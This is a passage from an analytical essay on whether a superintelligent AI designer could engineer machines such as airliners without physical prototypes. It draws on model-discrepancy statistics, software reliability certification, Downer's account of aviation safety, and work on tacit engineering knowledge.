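More computing power reduces this obstacle, and so does intelligence, as the 150-fold saving shows. A superintelligent designer could probably reduce it more than the other three, because nobody has shown that today's methods are close to the best possible.

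### Facts that no theory supplies

Even a computer of unlimited speed would need inputs. Engineers have a good formula for how fast a crack grows in a metal part under repeated load. In many metals, the growth per load cycle rises with roughly the third or fourth power of both the stress and the square root of the crack's length. If it is the fourth power, and the part can tolerate a crack much longer than the flaw it started from, the part's life is inversely proportional to the length of that initial flaw. A part with a 0.2-millimetre flaw then lasts a quarter as long as one with a 0.05-millimetre flaw. But the formula doesn't give the flaw's length, which depends on how that particular batch of metal solidified and how the part was machined.

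In July 1989 a titanium fan disk burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and 112 people died after the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Investigators traced the failure to a defect that had formed when a supplier melted the titanium about 18 years earlier. Even with a perfect theory of titanium, the engine's designers could not have known that this particular disk contained a defect. Someone had to inspect the disk to find out, and the investigators concluded that the airline's inspectors had missed a crack in it.

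*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* distinguishes, in a reply to a commenter, between the laws of physics and the details of a particular object. The laws are simple and leave traces in everything, so a good enough mind might extract more of them from existing data, whereas the details of one pinball table leave few traces anywhere except on the table. The reply expresses the hope that designing molecular machines is mostly a matter of laws. There is little reason to hope the same about the flaws in a batch of metal.

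A more intelligent designer could still make better use of indirect evidence, such as furnace records or an X-ray image that a human would misread, and could plan for the worst flaw that past batches make plausible. Both depend on existing measurements, which more computing power cannot replace. Planning from past batches may also fail when the manufacturer changes supplier.

### The gap between a model and reality

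*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) divides simulation error into numerical error, parameter error (from wrong inputs) and structural error (also called model error). *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the example of a falling ball. If the equations leave out air resistance, no choice of gravity and starting speed will make them match the ball's path all the way down.

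Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), gave statisticians their standard way of handling this gap. In the short form that O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, uses, it reads

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement, x is the conditions, such as speed and angle, and η is the simulator's output. θ stands for constants the engineer isn't sure of, and ε is the measurement error. The discrepancy, δ, is what must be added to the simulator's output to get the true value.

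Rearranging the formula gives δ as reality minus η. Running the simulator yields only η, so nobody can estimate δ from the simulator alone. If a simulator gives a wing's drag as 98 units, the true drag could be 103 (a δ of 5) or 96 (a δ of −2), and no number of further runs would help determine which.

However, experiments on the simulator can reveal part of the problem, which Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) call internal discrepancy in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*. An engineer refines the grid, varies constants that are normally fixed, or adds small random disturbances at each step, and sees how much the result changes. These experiments can't reveal the rest, called external discrepancy, which includes the effects of science that nobody knew to include in the simulator.

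Intelligence and computing power can reveal some model errors that would otherwise require physical tests to find. The equations of fluid motion are very reliable for ordinary air, so a direct simulation of a small patch of wing can expose errors in a turbulence formula without a wind tunnel. In such cases, enough computing power could remove the model error. Only comparison with measurements can show how large the error in the best available equations is.

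Measurements have their own limits, as O'Hagan shows with an imaginary machine that turns effort, x, into work. The engineer's model is work = βx, and the true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). If the engineer ignores this discrepancy and fits the model to data between x = 0.1 and x = 4, collecting more data increases confidence in a wrong value of β. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.565 with no apparent uncertainty. At x = 6, the fitted model predicts 3.39 units of work, but the machine delivers 3.0.

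Including δ largely corrects this within the range of the data, where predictions improve as measurements accumulate. It doesn't help much at x = 6, because none of the data show the effect of friction there. The data also can't separate the effects of β and δ. At x = 4 the machine delivers 2.17, which fits β = 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 and β = 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.17 equally well. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) confirms that more data alone may never resolve the ambiguity, and that analysts have to assume something about the form of the error.

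A better designer could supply a better assumption. O'Hagan suggests including what an engineer knows about friction, that it causes no loss at zero effort and increasing losses as effort rises. Such knowledge can replace some measurements, but it has to be right where there are no data to check it.

### Machine-learned simulators

A machine-learned simulator learns to predict the answer from examples instead of solving equations. The examples can be measurements or the output of a slow conventional program. Training takes a lot of computing, but afterwards each answer may take seconds, so a designer can try thousands of shapes. A simulator trained only on conventional simulations inherits their model error. Engineers can also train a program on measurements to estimate that error, a method that Smyl covers.

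Such simulators are least reliable outside their training data, as an experiment in weather forecasting shows. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), removed all the strongest storms (categories 3 to 5) from the training data of an AI weather model. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately and underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from storms elsewhere. This suggests that a simulator will be more reliable for a new wing that combines familiar kinds of flow than for one that produces a kind of flow no earlier wing did.

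In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three programs that predict the forces between atoms in materials. The programs were trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions, and they underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and in other strained arrangements. Because the errors were all in the same direction, retraining with a single extra data point could correct much of them. That data point came from a quantum calculation, so retraining brought the programs closer to the calculation they imitate. Whether it also brought them closer to a real metal depends on how accurate that calculation is.

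The most hopeful recent result combines learning with assumptions about the physics. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) predicted how heat affects the layered mirrors in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their method was accurate at temperatures far above those in its training data, and did much better than existing calibration methods. But the analyst has to specify beforehand the average discrepancy over parts of the range, with zero as the default, and if that figure is wrong, the data may not show it. The result is good evidence that extrapolation can work, but it gives less reason to think a designer can know beforehand when it will.

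### Designing around the unpredictable

A designer does not have to predict everything. Heninger points out that expert pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* thought control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that demand a genius. Designers have even more freedom than players because they can choose the system whose behavior they need to predict.

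One way to use that freedom is to pick a design whose performance barely depends on the unknowns. In the 1950s the Japanese tile maker Ina Seito had a kiln that heated unevenly, so its tiles came out in different sizes. Its engineers raised the lime content of the clay from 1% to 5% without changing the kiln, and the sizes then varied much less. They didn't have to predict the temperature at each point in the kiln, but they still needed experiments to find the recipe.

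Insensitive designs usually give up some peak performance. If engineers shape a wing for the lowest possible drag at one cruising speed, its drag may climb steeply at a slightly different speed. A shape that works well over a range of speeds has a little more drag at that cruising speed. The method still relies on the designer's prediction of what the design is insensitive to, and it fails when that prediction is wrong.

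Feedback control replaces a long prediction with many short ones. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time, and the error would grow fivefold between nudges instead of 244-million-fold. In an aircraft, sensors measure the motion and a computer moves the control surfaces to correct it. In the simplest arrangement, the aircraft achieves a fraction G/(1 + G) of the commanded motion, where G is the combined strength of the controller and the control surface. If the designer calculates that G is 100 but the surface is 30% weaker than expected, G is 70 and the fraction falls only from 99.0% to 98.6%.

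The sensors, computers and actuators that feedback requires add cost and can break. Feedback also depends on corrections arriving in time. In 1993 a Saab Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm after the pilot made large, rapid stick movements. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and fell behind the commands, and the aircraft went out of control. Feedback also cannot repair a part that has already snapped. It works by measuring during operation what the designer did not measure beforehand, so it suits errors that show up early and do little harm at first.

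Margin covers errors that feedback can't correct, but the extra weight can greatly reduce performance. Suppose a rocket can put 10 tonnes into orbit, including a 4-tonne upper stage and 6 tonnes of payload. Making the stage 25% heavier to allow for an uncertain structural load reduces the payload by a tonne, or one sixth.

Margin also protects only against effects that the designer has thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was strong enough for steady winds much faster than the 68 kilometres per hour in which it collapsed in 1940. The wind made the deck twist back and forth until it tore apart, which the designers had not allowed for. Adding steel to resist a stronger steady wind might not have saved it. To choose a margin sensibly, a designer needs only a limit on how large the discrepancy could be. That limit is much easier to establish than the exact value, but for a new kind of machine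 it normally still takes some tests.

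## How many tests a better designer would still need

A designer who has all the relevant facts can still misapply them, and in a large machine a single mistake may spoil the first build.

### The odds of first-time success

First-time success means that the first complete build meets its requirements without redesign. Suppose a design rests on n independent decisions that must all be right, and the designer gets each one right with probability p. Then

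chance of first-time success = p^n

For 1,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, a p of 0.999 gives about a 37% chance of a design with no mistakes. With 10,000 decisions, p has to be 0.9999 for the same chance and 0.99999 for about 90%. When mistakes are rare, the formula is very close to e^(−m), where m = n(1 − p) is the average number of mistakes per design. A designer who makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision can therefore design a machine with ten times as many decisions and have about the same chance of making no mistakes.

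The same m gives a rough count of prototypes. If each failed build exposes one mistake, and engineers correct it without making another, a project needs m + 1 builds on average. Reducing m from 10 to 1 saves nine builds. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 saves about one more, and eliminating mistakes entirely saves only another tenth of a build.

Design margin makes some mistakes harmless. If it absorbs nine in ten, m falls from 1 to 0.1, the same as if the designer made a tenth as many mistakes. But extra margin, such as a thicker spar, does not protect against errors like a valve drawn backwards.

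The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they cluster. One misread requirement can lead to ten wrong decisions. Suppose this happens in one project in ten and the designer makes no other mistakes. The average is still one wrong decision per design, but 90% of designs work first time instead of 37%. The formula therefore doesn't prove that complex machines can't work first time.

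Clustering weakens redundancy, the practice of fitting spare components so that a machine survives if one fails. Suppose three versions of a flight-control program vote on every command, each is wrong once in a million commands, and they issue one command per second. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same command in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they always fail together, it is about 1 in 280, the same as for a single version.

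Real programs fall somewhere in between. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One cause, according to Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes in the same places. A single superintelligent designer who wrote all the versions would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would probably appear in more than one version.

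### Choosing the tests that teach most

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much the experimenter expects to learn from it. Statisticians now call the approach Bayesian experimental design. The designer lists the possibilities and gives each a probability, then works out how those probabilities would change after every result that a test could have. The best test is the one with the largest expected gain:

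expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the test

The usual measure of uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail test gives the designer at most one bit of information, and only if passing and failing are equally likely. If the designer is already 99% sure that a part will pass, the test gives at most 0.08 bits.

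Suppose a prototype engine shakes, and its engineers have a list of 1,024 equally likely causes. Checking them one at a time would take about 512 checks on average. A better designer looks for tests that the engine would pass under half of the remaining causes and fail under the other half. Each test halves the list, so ten leave a single cause. Nine can't be enough, because nine pass-or-fail tests have only 512 possible sets of results.

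Two tests may suffice if each has 32 distinguishable outcomes. Measuring which of 32 bands the shaking frequency falls into might cut the list from 1,024 causes to 32, and a suitable temperature measurement might then separate those 32. In general, k tests with r outcomes each can tell apart at most r^k possibilities, and no designer can get around that limit. Better planning reduces the number of tests from 512 to ten, and better instruments reduce it to two.

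Unreliable tests raise that minimum. If a pass-or-fail test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so finding the cause with near certainty takes at least 19 such tests on average.

Background knowledge lowers the number of tests needed because it shortens the list of possible causes before testing starts. If records from earlier engines rule out all but four causes, two pass-or-fail tests are enough. The designer can skip testing only if existing data identify the cause or leave only causes that the same repair would fix. This also assumes that the true cause is on the list. A more intelligent designer would presumably write a better list and be quicker to notice a result that nothing on it explains, but would still need a test to get that result.

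### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth running when its expected value exceeds its cost, including the cost of delay. It has no value for the design if the designer would do the same thing whatever the result.

Suppose a pump has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, which would cost $5 million to correct now and $50 million after production begins. A test that catches 90% of such flaws has an expected value of

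0.1 × 0.9 × ($50 million − $5 million) = $4.05 million

If the test costs $2 million, the designer should run it. A better designer whose pumps have only a 1% chance of a flaw should skip it, because the test is then worth only about $400,000. But if the flaw could bring down an airliner and cost $5 billion, the same test is worth about $45 million to the better designer, who should skip it only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 2,200.

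Greater intelligence therefore first removes the need for tests that guard against failures with minor consequences. It can also make some tests unnecessary by improving simulations until a physical test would rarely add anything. But Littlewood and Strigini would ask how anyone knows that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 2,200. The designer may have excellent reasons for the figure, but a regulator who can't follow them has to look for other evidence.

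### Proving that failures are rare

Aviation authorities require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight-hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways of causing a catastrophe, there are 100 ways in all. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each has to be rarer than about once in a billion hours.

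Suppose a regulator wanted to confirm this by running the system and watching for failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To have 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, the regulator has to run the test for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05

t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

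One copy running day and night would take about 340,000 years to complete the test. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years, without a single failure. The designer's intelligence does not shorten the test, because the calculation depends only on hours and failures.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would fail once in 10 billion hours on average, so even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

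They also tried extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

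Testing faster than real time helps in special cases. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant, they derive

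chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million is about 0.1%. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion good hours has to see a billion first. Anyone who is confident after a short test got most of that confidence from somewhere else.

Engineers can also pull a metal fitting until it breaks and measure how much strength it had to spare. If strengths follow a bell curve, and the average strength is six standard deviations above the load, only about one fitting in a billion is too weak. A few dozen samples are enough for a fair estimate of the average and the spread. But they can't show that the curve holds that far from the average, and the strength of a part with a hidden defect, such as the titanium disk that burst over Iowa in 1989, doesn't follow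 the same curve as the strength of sound parts. Even this limited estimate is rarely possible for software, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, because software tends to fail on odd combinations of inputs instead of under a heavier load.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject. By then, fast computers had made it practical to simulate very long tests, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. The paper also rejected the reading that the earlier work had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. It said the limit depends on the system and on how much people know about similar ones.

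### Downer's argument from the record of airliners

Airliners do seem to be about as reliable as their certificates imply. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, argues that neither calculation nor testing can explain this. He attributes it mostly to long service and cautious design changes.

Officially, regulators test the parts and then use calculations about redundancy to reach the billion-hour figure for the whole aircraft. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, objects that a test resembles real life only in the ways the testers thought of. For example, to find out whether an engine can withstand a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and at what speed. The redundancy calculations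 have similar gaps. An aircraft can fly with one engine out, but a flock of birds may hit more than one engine, and an engine that explodes may damage other parts of the aircraft.

Such gaps matter little for a machine that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. If it may fail only once in 100,000 hours, engineers have to understand events ten times as rare, and the same is true of each further tenfold increase. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this the "march of nines". He argues that something nobody thought to test is bound to matter well before engineers reach one failure in a billion hours.

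He attributes the good record to regulators in practice judging a new airliner by its predecessors, which it closely resembles. Manufacturers change little at a time. They put composite materials and fly-by-wire (in which computers relay the pilot's commands) into airliners only after air forces had used both for decades. Investigators study every crash and near miss, and because designs stay similar, a lesson from one aircraft still applies to the next.

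One of Downer's examples is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. The cabins of two Comets burst in flight in 1954 after cracks spread from the corners of openings in the fuselage, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. De Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin thousands of times, but the section lasted misleadingly long because engineers had earlier put it under much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around the openings.

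Concorde, which broke with earlier designs in almost every respect, is Downer's main example of what happens without this caution. It made only about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which by his reckoning makes it ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is thin evidence for that comparison, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The record doesn't show that Concorde was as safe as other airliners either, and an aircraft that flies so little can't produce enough evidence to settle the question.

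Downer's history of how people made airliners reliable is persuasive, but a better designer might not have needed as many accidents. Gun makers had for decades strengthened barrels by deliberately over-pressurising them, so someone who connected that practice with the Comet test might have distrusted the test's result before any passengers died. A better designer could also learn more from the service records airlines already have. That would help most with aircraft that resemble existing ones, and much less with an aircraft as new as Concorde was.

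### Ways around the billion-hour test

Engineers have looked for other ways to reach the same confidence, and redundancy is the oldest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using separately designed versions brings some gain in reliability over a single version, but the versions tend to fail together, so engineers can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual ones.

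Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply something else. They pair a complex channel, A, with a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults at all. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain, a cautious estimate is then

chance that the system fails ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

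The formula allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails once in 10,000 uses and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million uses. By the same arithmetic as before, showing A's failure rate takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, while testing the pair directly would take 3 million. The 1% has to come from analysis of B, and the analyst could be wrong about both A and B for the same reason. The method also works only where a simple backup can do the job, which is true of shutting down a reactor but not of flying an airliner through a whole flight.

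Formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, could supply that kind of confidence in B. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 view that proof could not yet give practically complete assurance for any real problem is therefore out of date. More intelligent designers could presumably prove much larger programs correct, and Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems from the start so that proof is feasible.

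But Littlewood and Strigini's deeper objection still stands, because a proof is about a formal description, which may not match the world. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The program did what its specification required, so a proof that the code met the specification would not have prevented the crashes. Similarly, a proof about the equations for a wing or a turbine blade would not reduce the model error.

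The remaining source of confidence is experience with similar designs. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, notes that the Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours with no catastrophic software failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record alone gives only an even chance of another 100 million hours without one. A designer's past successes also count as evidence. If an observer starts out ignorant and sees n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next design succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a designer needs 98 successes in a row to reach 99% confidence. Each of those designs would have to run for a very long time before anyone could call it a success. The formula also assumes that the next design is as similar to the others as they are to one another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can measure this similarity, and question whether an automatic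 landing system is similar to fly-by-wire. The 737 MAX closely resembled earlier 737s, but the differences were enough to cause the crashes.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine these kinds of evidence. If f is the chance that a program has no dangerous faults, and q is the chance that a faulty one fails on any given flight, then

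chance of n flights without failure = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The chance of surviving n flights never falls below f, however large n becomes. With f at 99% and q at 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving the first 1,000 flights is 99.9%, and the chance of surviving 100 million is still 99%. This may explain why certifiers approve software after far less than a billion hours of testing. They need strong grounds for the value of f, which come from checking the program and from experience with other programs, and enough flight tests to cover the possibility that the program is faulty.

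About 1,000 test flights are too few to give confidence in a fleet over its whole life. Rushby and colleagues argue that they can be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. Six months without a failure then justify confidence in the next six, with more aircraft. An airliner's passengers therefore take part in a test that continues for years after certification. A more intelligent designer could shorten that test only by giving regulators better reasons to believe in f.

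## Whether one mind could hold a whole aircraft design

Two brothers designed the 1903 Wright Flyer, and one mechanic built its engine. A new airliner takes thousands of engineers. One explanation is that an airliner requires more knowledge than one person can learn. Another is that much of this knowledge is unwritten, so a designer can get it only from colleagues or experience. A third is that people who think independently catch one another's mistakes. An AI that remembered far more than any person and could run many copies of itself would overcome some of these limits more easily than others.

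### More than one person can learn

The best-known argument from sheer quantity is *I, Pencil* (1958), in which the American free-market writer Leonard Read claims that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The wood is Californian cedar, the graphite comes from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and the lacquer needs castor oil. Read counts loggers, miners, dam builders and even lighthouse keepers among the millions of people who contribute, with no "master mind" directing them. *Contra EY* uses the essay to argue that an AI would need people until it had replaced their whole supply chain.

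But Read is writing about manufacture and trade, and a designer needs to know much less. A pencil designer has to know how cedar sharpens and how dark a line graphite leaves, but not how to fell a tree. Aircraft designers likewise order an alloy by its specification without knowing how to run a smelter.

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) defines a personbyte as the amount of knowledge one person can hold. A product that requires 100 personbytes takes an organisation of at least 100 people who know different things, or a network of organisations, to make. The book notes that an American undergraduate degree has taken four years for four centuries. As knowledge grew, universities added subjects instead of years. Firms have a similar limit. CFA Institute's *Why Information Grows*, a review of César Hidalgo's book of that name, describes a "firmbyte",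 the point at which a company does better to work with another company than to develop everything itself.

The personbyte depends on how fast people learn and how long they live, so it can't be used to estimate how much an AI could hold. Airbus has said the A380 has about 2.5 million different part numbers. A phone could store 1,000 words about each, but an engineer reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 83 years to read them all once.

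A designer must also know how the parts affect each other, and people seem to have the most trouble with this. *Predictability of Change in Engineering* (Eckert, Clarkson and Earl, 2005) reports that a helicopter's deputy chief engineers, who should have the best overview in their team, understand 50% to 70% of the helicopter in detail. This is a rough estimate from studies based largely on interviews. Engineers at Westland, the helicopter's maker, could not divide their aircraft into fully separate modules at reasonable cost because balance and vibration link so many of its systems, according to Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*.

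Someone who understands a random 60% of the parts understands both ends of only 36% of the links between them (0.6 × 0.6). If 100 specialists each know a different 1% of the parts, only about 1% of all possible links join two parts that the same specialist knows. Companies do much better because they give closely linked parts to the same team, but some links always cross team boundaries.

Eckert and colleagues describe a diesel engine company that replaced a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. The engineers forgot that the metal sensor also earthed a neighbouring component, and they found out when the prototype engine failed. In an experiment on predicting the effects of a change, two analytically trained engineers each followed one chain of consequences and explored only a small part of the possibilities. A third relied on memories of past changes and, according to colleagues,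 did not separate direct effects from indirect ones.

An AI with the whole design in memory could follow every chain of links that it knew about or could work out, and would probably have caught the earthing mistake on paper. One commenter on *Contra EY* observed that almost any software failure looks avoidable in hindsight to someone smarter, yet people still can't develop large programs without trial and error. The earthing mistake also looks avoidable in hindsight. But if nobody has discovered that two parts affect each other, a complete set of drawings may not reveal it.

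### The case for fewer minds

Dividing a design among many people causes mistakes of its own. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that conceptual integrity is the most important consideration in designing a system. He meant that a system should follow one consistent set of ideas, from one mind or very few, even if that means leaving out good ideas that don't fit. Brooks also noted that communication grows faster than the team, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. That is 45 pairs for ten people and about half a million for a thousand.

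Brooks wanted the chief designer, whom he called the architect, to decide what the system would do for its users, and other people to decide how to build it. He did not expect the architect to know every detail or to get the design right the first time. His book advised teams to plan to throw the first version away, since they would end up doing so anyway. In the 1995 edition he withdrew that advice and instead recommended getting a simple version working early and growing it in steps, which still involves plenty of trials.

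The Airbus A380 shows how expensive a divided design can be. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Germany and Spain used an older version of the design program CATIA than those in France and Britain, and wiring data did not pass reliably between the two versions. When workers in Toulouse tried to install wire bundles from Hamburg, many were too short. Deliveries slipped by nearly two years, and in 2006 Airbus's parent company expected the delays to cost it €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

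Airbus already had the knowledge of physics and materials it needed to avoid the A380's wiring problem. A single designer with one model of the aircraft would probably have made the wires long enough without any extra tests. But Airbus could also have done this by putting all its sites on the same software, so the A380 is better evidence for sharing a model than for having one mind hold the whole design.

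Lockheed's Skunk Works, which Kelly Johnson set up in 1943, deliberately kept its teams small. One of Johnson's 14 rules was to use 10% to 25% as many people as a normal project would. The group finished its first aircraft, the prototype of the P-80 jet fighter, very quickly, but the air intake ducts collapsed during a ground run and damaged the engine. The aircraft first flew in January 1944 with a replacement engine.

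Another of Johnson's rules is that a contractor must flight-test its own aircraft, or it will quickly lose the ability to design others. He evidently thought that designers stay competent by seeing where their predictions fail. Small teams probably helped Lockheed make fewer communication mistakes and correct the rest faster, but Johnson, the company's best-known advocate of small teams, wanted designers closer to the tests.

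### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have but have not written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied nuclear weapon designers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, a later generation would have to come close to reinventing the weapons. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that the designers they interviewed at two American laboratories insisted that large computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. Only a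 few dozen people in the country had full experience, and the number was falling as they retired. They add that the Soviet Union and Britain each set out to copy an existing design and took longer than the original project had.

These delays are weaker evidence than the interviews, because the copying countries also had to build whole industries, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge for the Soviet case. The interviews have a weakness too, since experts have an interest in saying that a computer can't replace them. But the claim is plausible for any field where calculations are imperfect. An experienced designer's judgement presumably consists partly of memories of where earlier calculations disagreed with tests, and an AI that had read only the published equations would not have those memories.

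Engineers have turned some tacit knowledge into written knowledge. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, describes a case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1918 American pilots could tell a pleasant aircraft from a dangerous one but could not give a designer a figure to aim for. By 1943 engineers and test pilots had worked out specifications, such as how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra g of acceleration. A designer today can look these up, but the engineers and pilots had to fly and measure many aircraft to produce them.

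Vincenti divided what engineers know into six kinds: basic design concepts, specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations and "design instrumentalities", which include ways of thinking and skill in judgement. He also listed seven ways engineers gain knowledge, at least three of which (experimental research, production and direct trial) normally involve hardware. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) argues that his list of kinds omits methods, the explicit procedures that engineers teach one another. It notes that his examples come from aircraft design before computer tools were widespread, and that companies have since put more of their practice into formal methods. An AI would therefore find more about aircraft design written down than a newcomer would have in 1950.

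An AI may not need a written account of what designers know. Nobody has ever stated all the rules of English, yet language models learned to write it from examples. A program could similarly learn a designer's judgement from thousands of past predictions and their test results, if a company had kept them. *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018) attributes human teamwork to limits on how well people reason, learn and pass on what they know. An AI could avoid the last of these limits by passing a skill it had acquired to every copy at once, and it would not retire. But if the records don't exist and the experts won't or can't explain their judgement, the AI has to learn from hardware, as the experts did.

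Sometimes there is no expert to ask. Between 1946 and 1948, Vincenti ran a supersonic wind tunnel at the Ames laboratory in California. Vincenti (2001) recounts in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* that a new theory by Allen Puckett predicted a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest line was 20% of the way back instead of 50%. In tunnel tests at 1.53 times the speed of sound, the wing with its thickest line at 20% had more drag.

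Puckett's theory left out friction, which depends heavily on where the boundary layer changes from smooth to turbulent. Vincenti's team could not predict that point, so they could calculate the drag only for air that was smooth everywhere or turbulent everywhere. To find it, they coated the wings with a liquid, mostly glycerin, that dries faster under turbulent air. The air was smooth over about three quarters of the wing that was thickest at the middle, but over only a quarter of the other.

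A better mind might have suspected this beforehand. Engineers already knew from slower flight that the boundary layer tends to turn turbulent where pressure rises along the surface, and Puckett's theory implied rising pressure over more of the forward-ridged wing. Someone who combined these facts could have predicted that friction would be a disadvantage for that wing. Predicting that the friction would outweigh the saving in wave drag was much harder, and in 1946 it required a measurement.

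### Catching one another's mistakes

Suppose each reviewer of a design independently catches 70% of its mistakes. One reviewer misses 30%, two together miss 9%, and three miss 2.7%. Now suppose a fifth of the mistakes rest on an assumption everyone shares, so no reviewer catches them. Three reviewers then miss about 22%, and adding more cannot bring that below 20%. Eckert and colleagues observe that mistakes based on a design team's shared assumptions may not be discovered until late in a project, when many parts are finished and changes are expensive.

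Copies of one AI have the same training, so they probably share more assumptions than human colleagues do. A thousand copies reviewing a drawing may therefore miss the same errors, much as one engineer might when rereading it. Giving the copies different information or instructions should help somewhat. Using models from several companies should also help, although those models learn from much of the same text.

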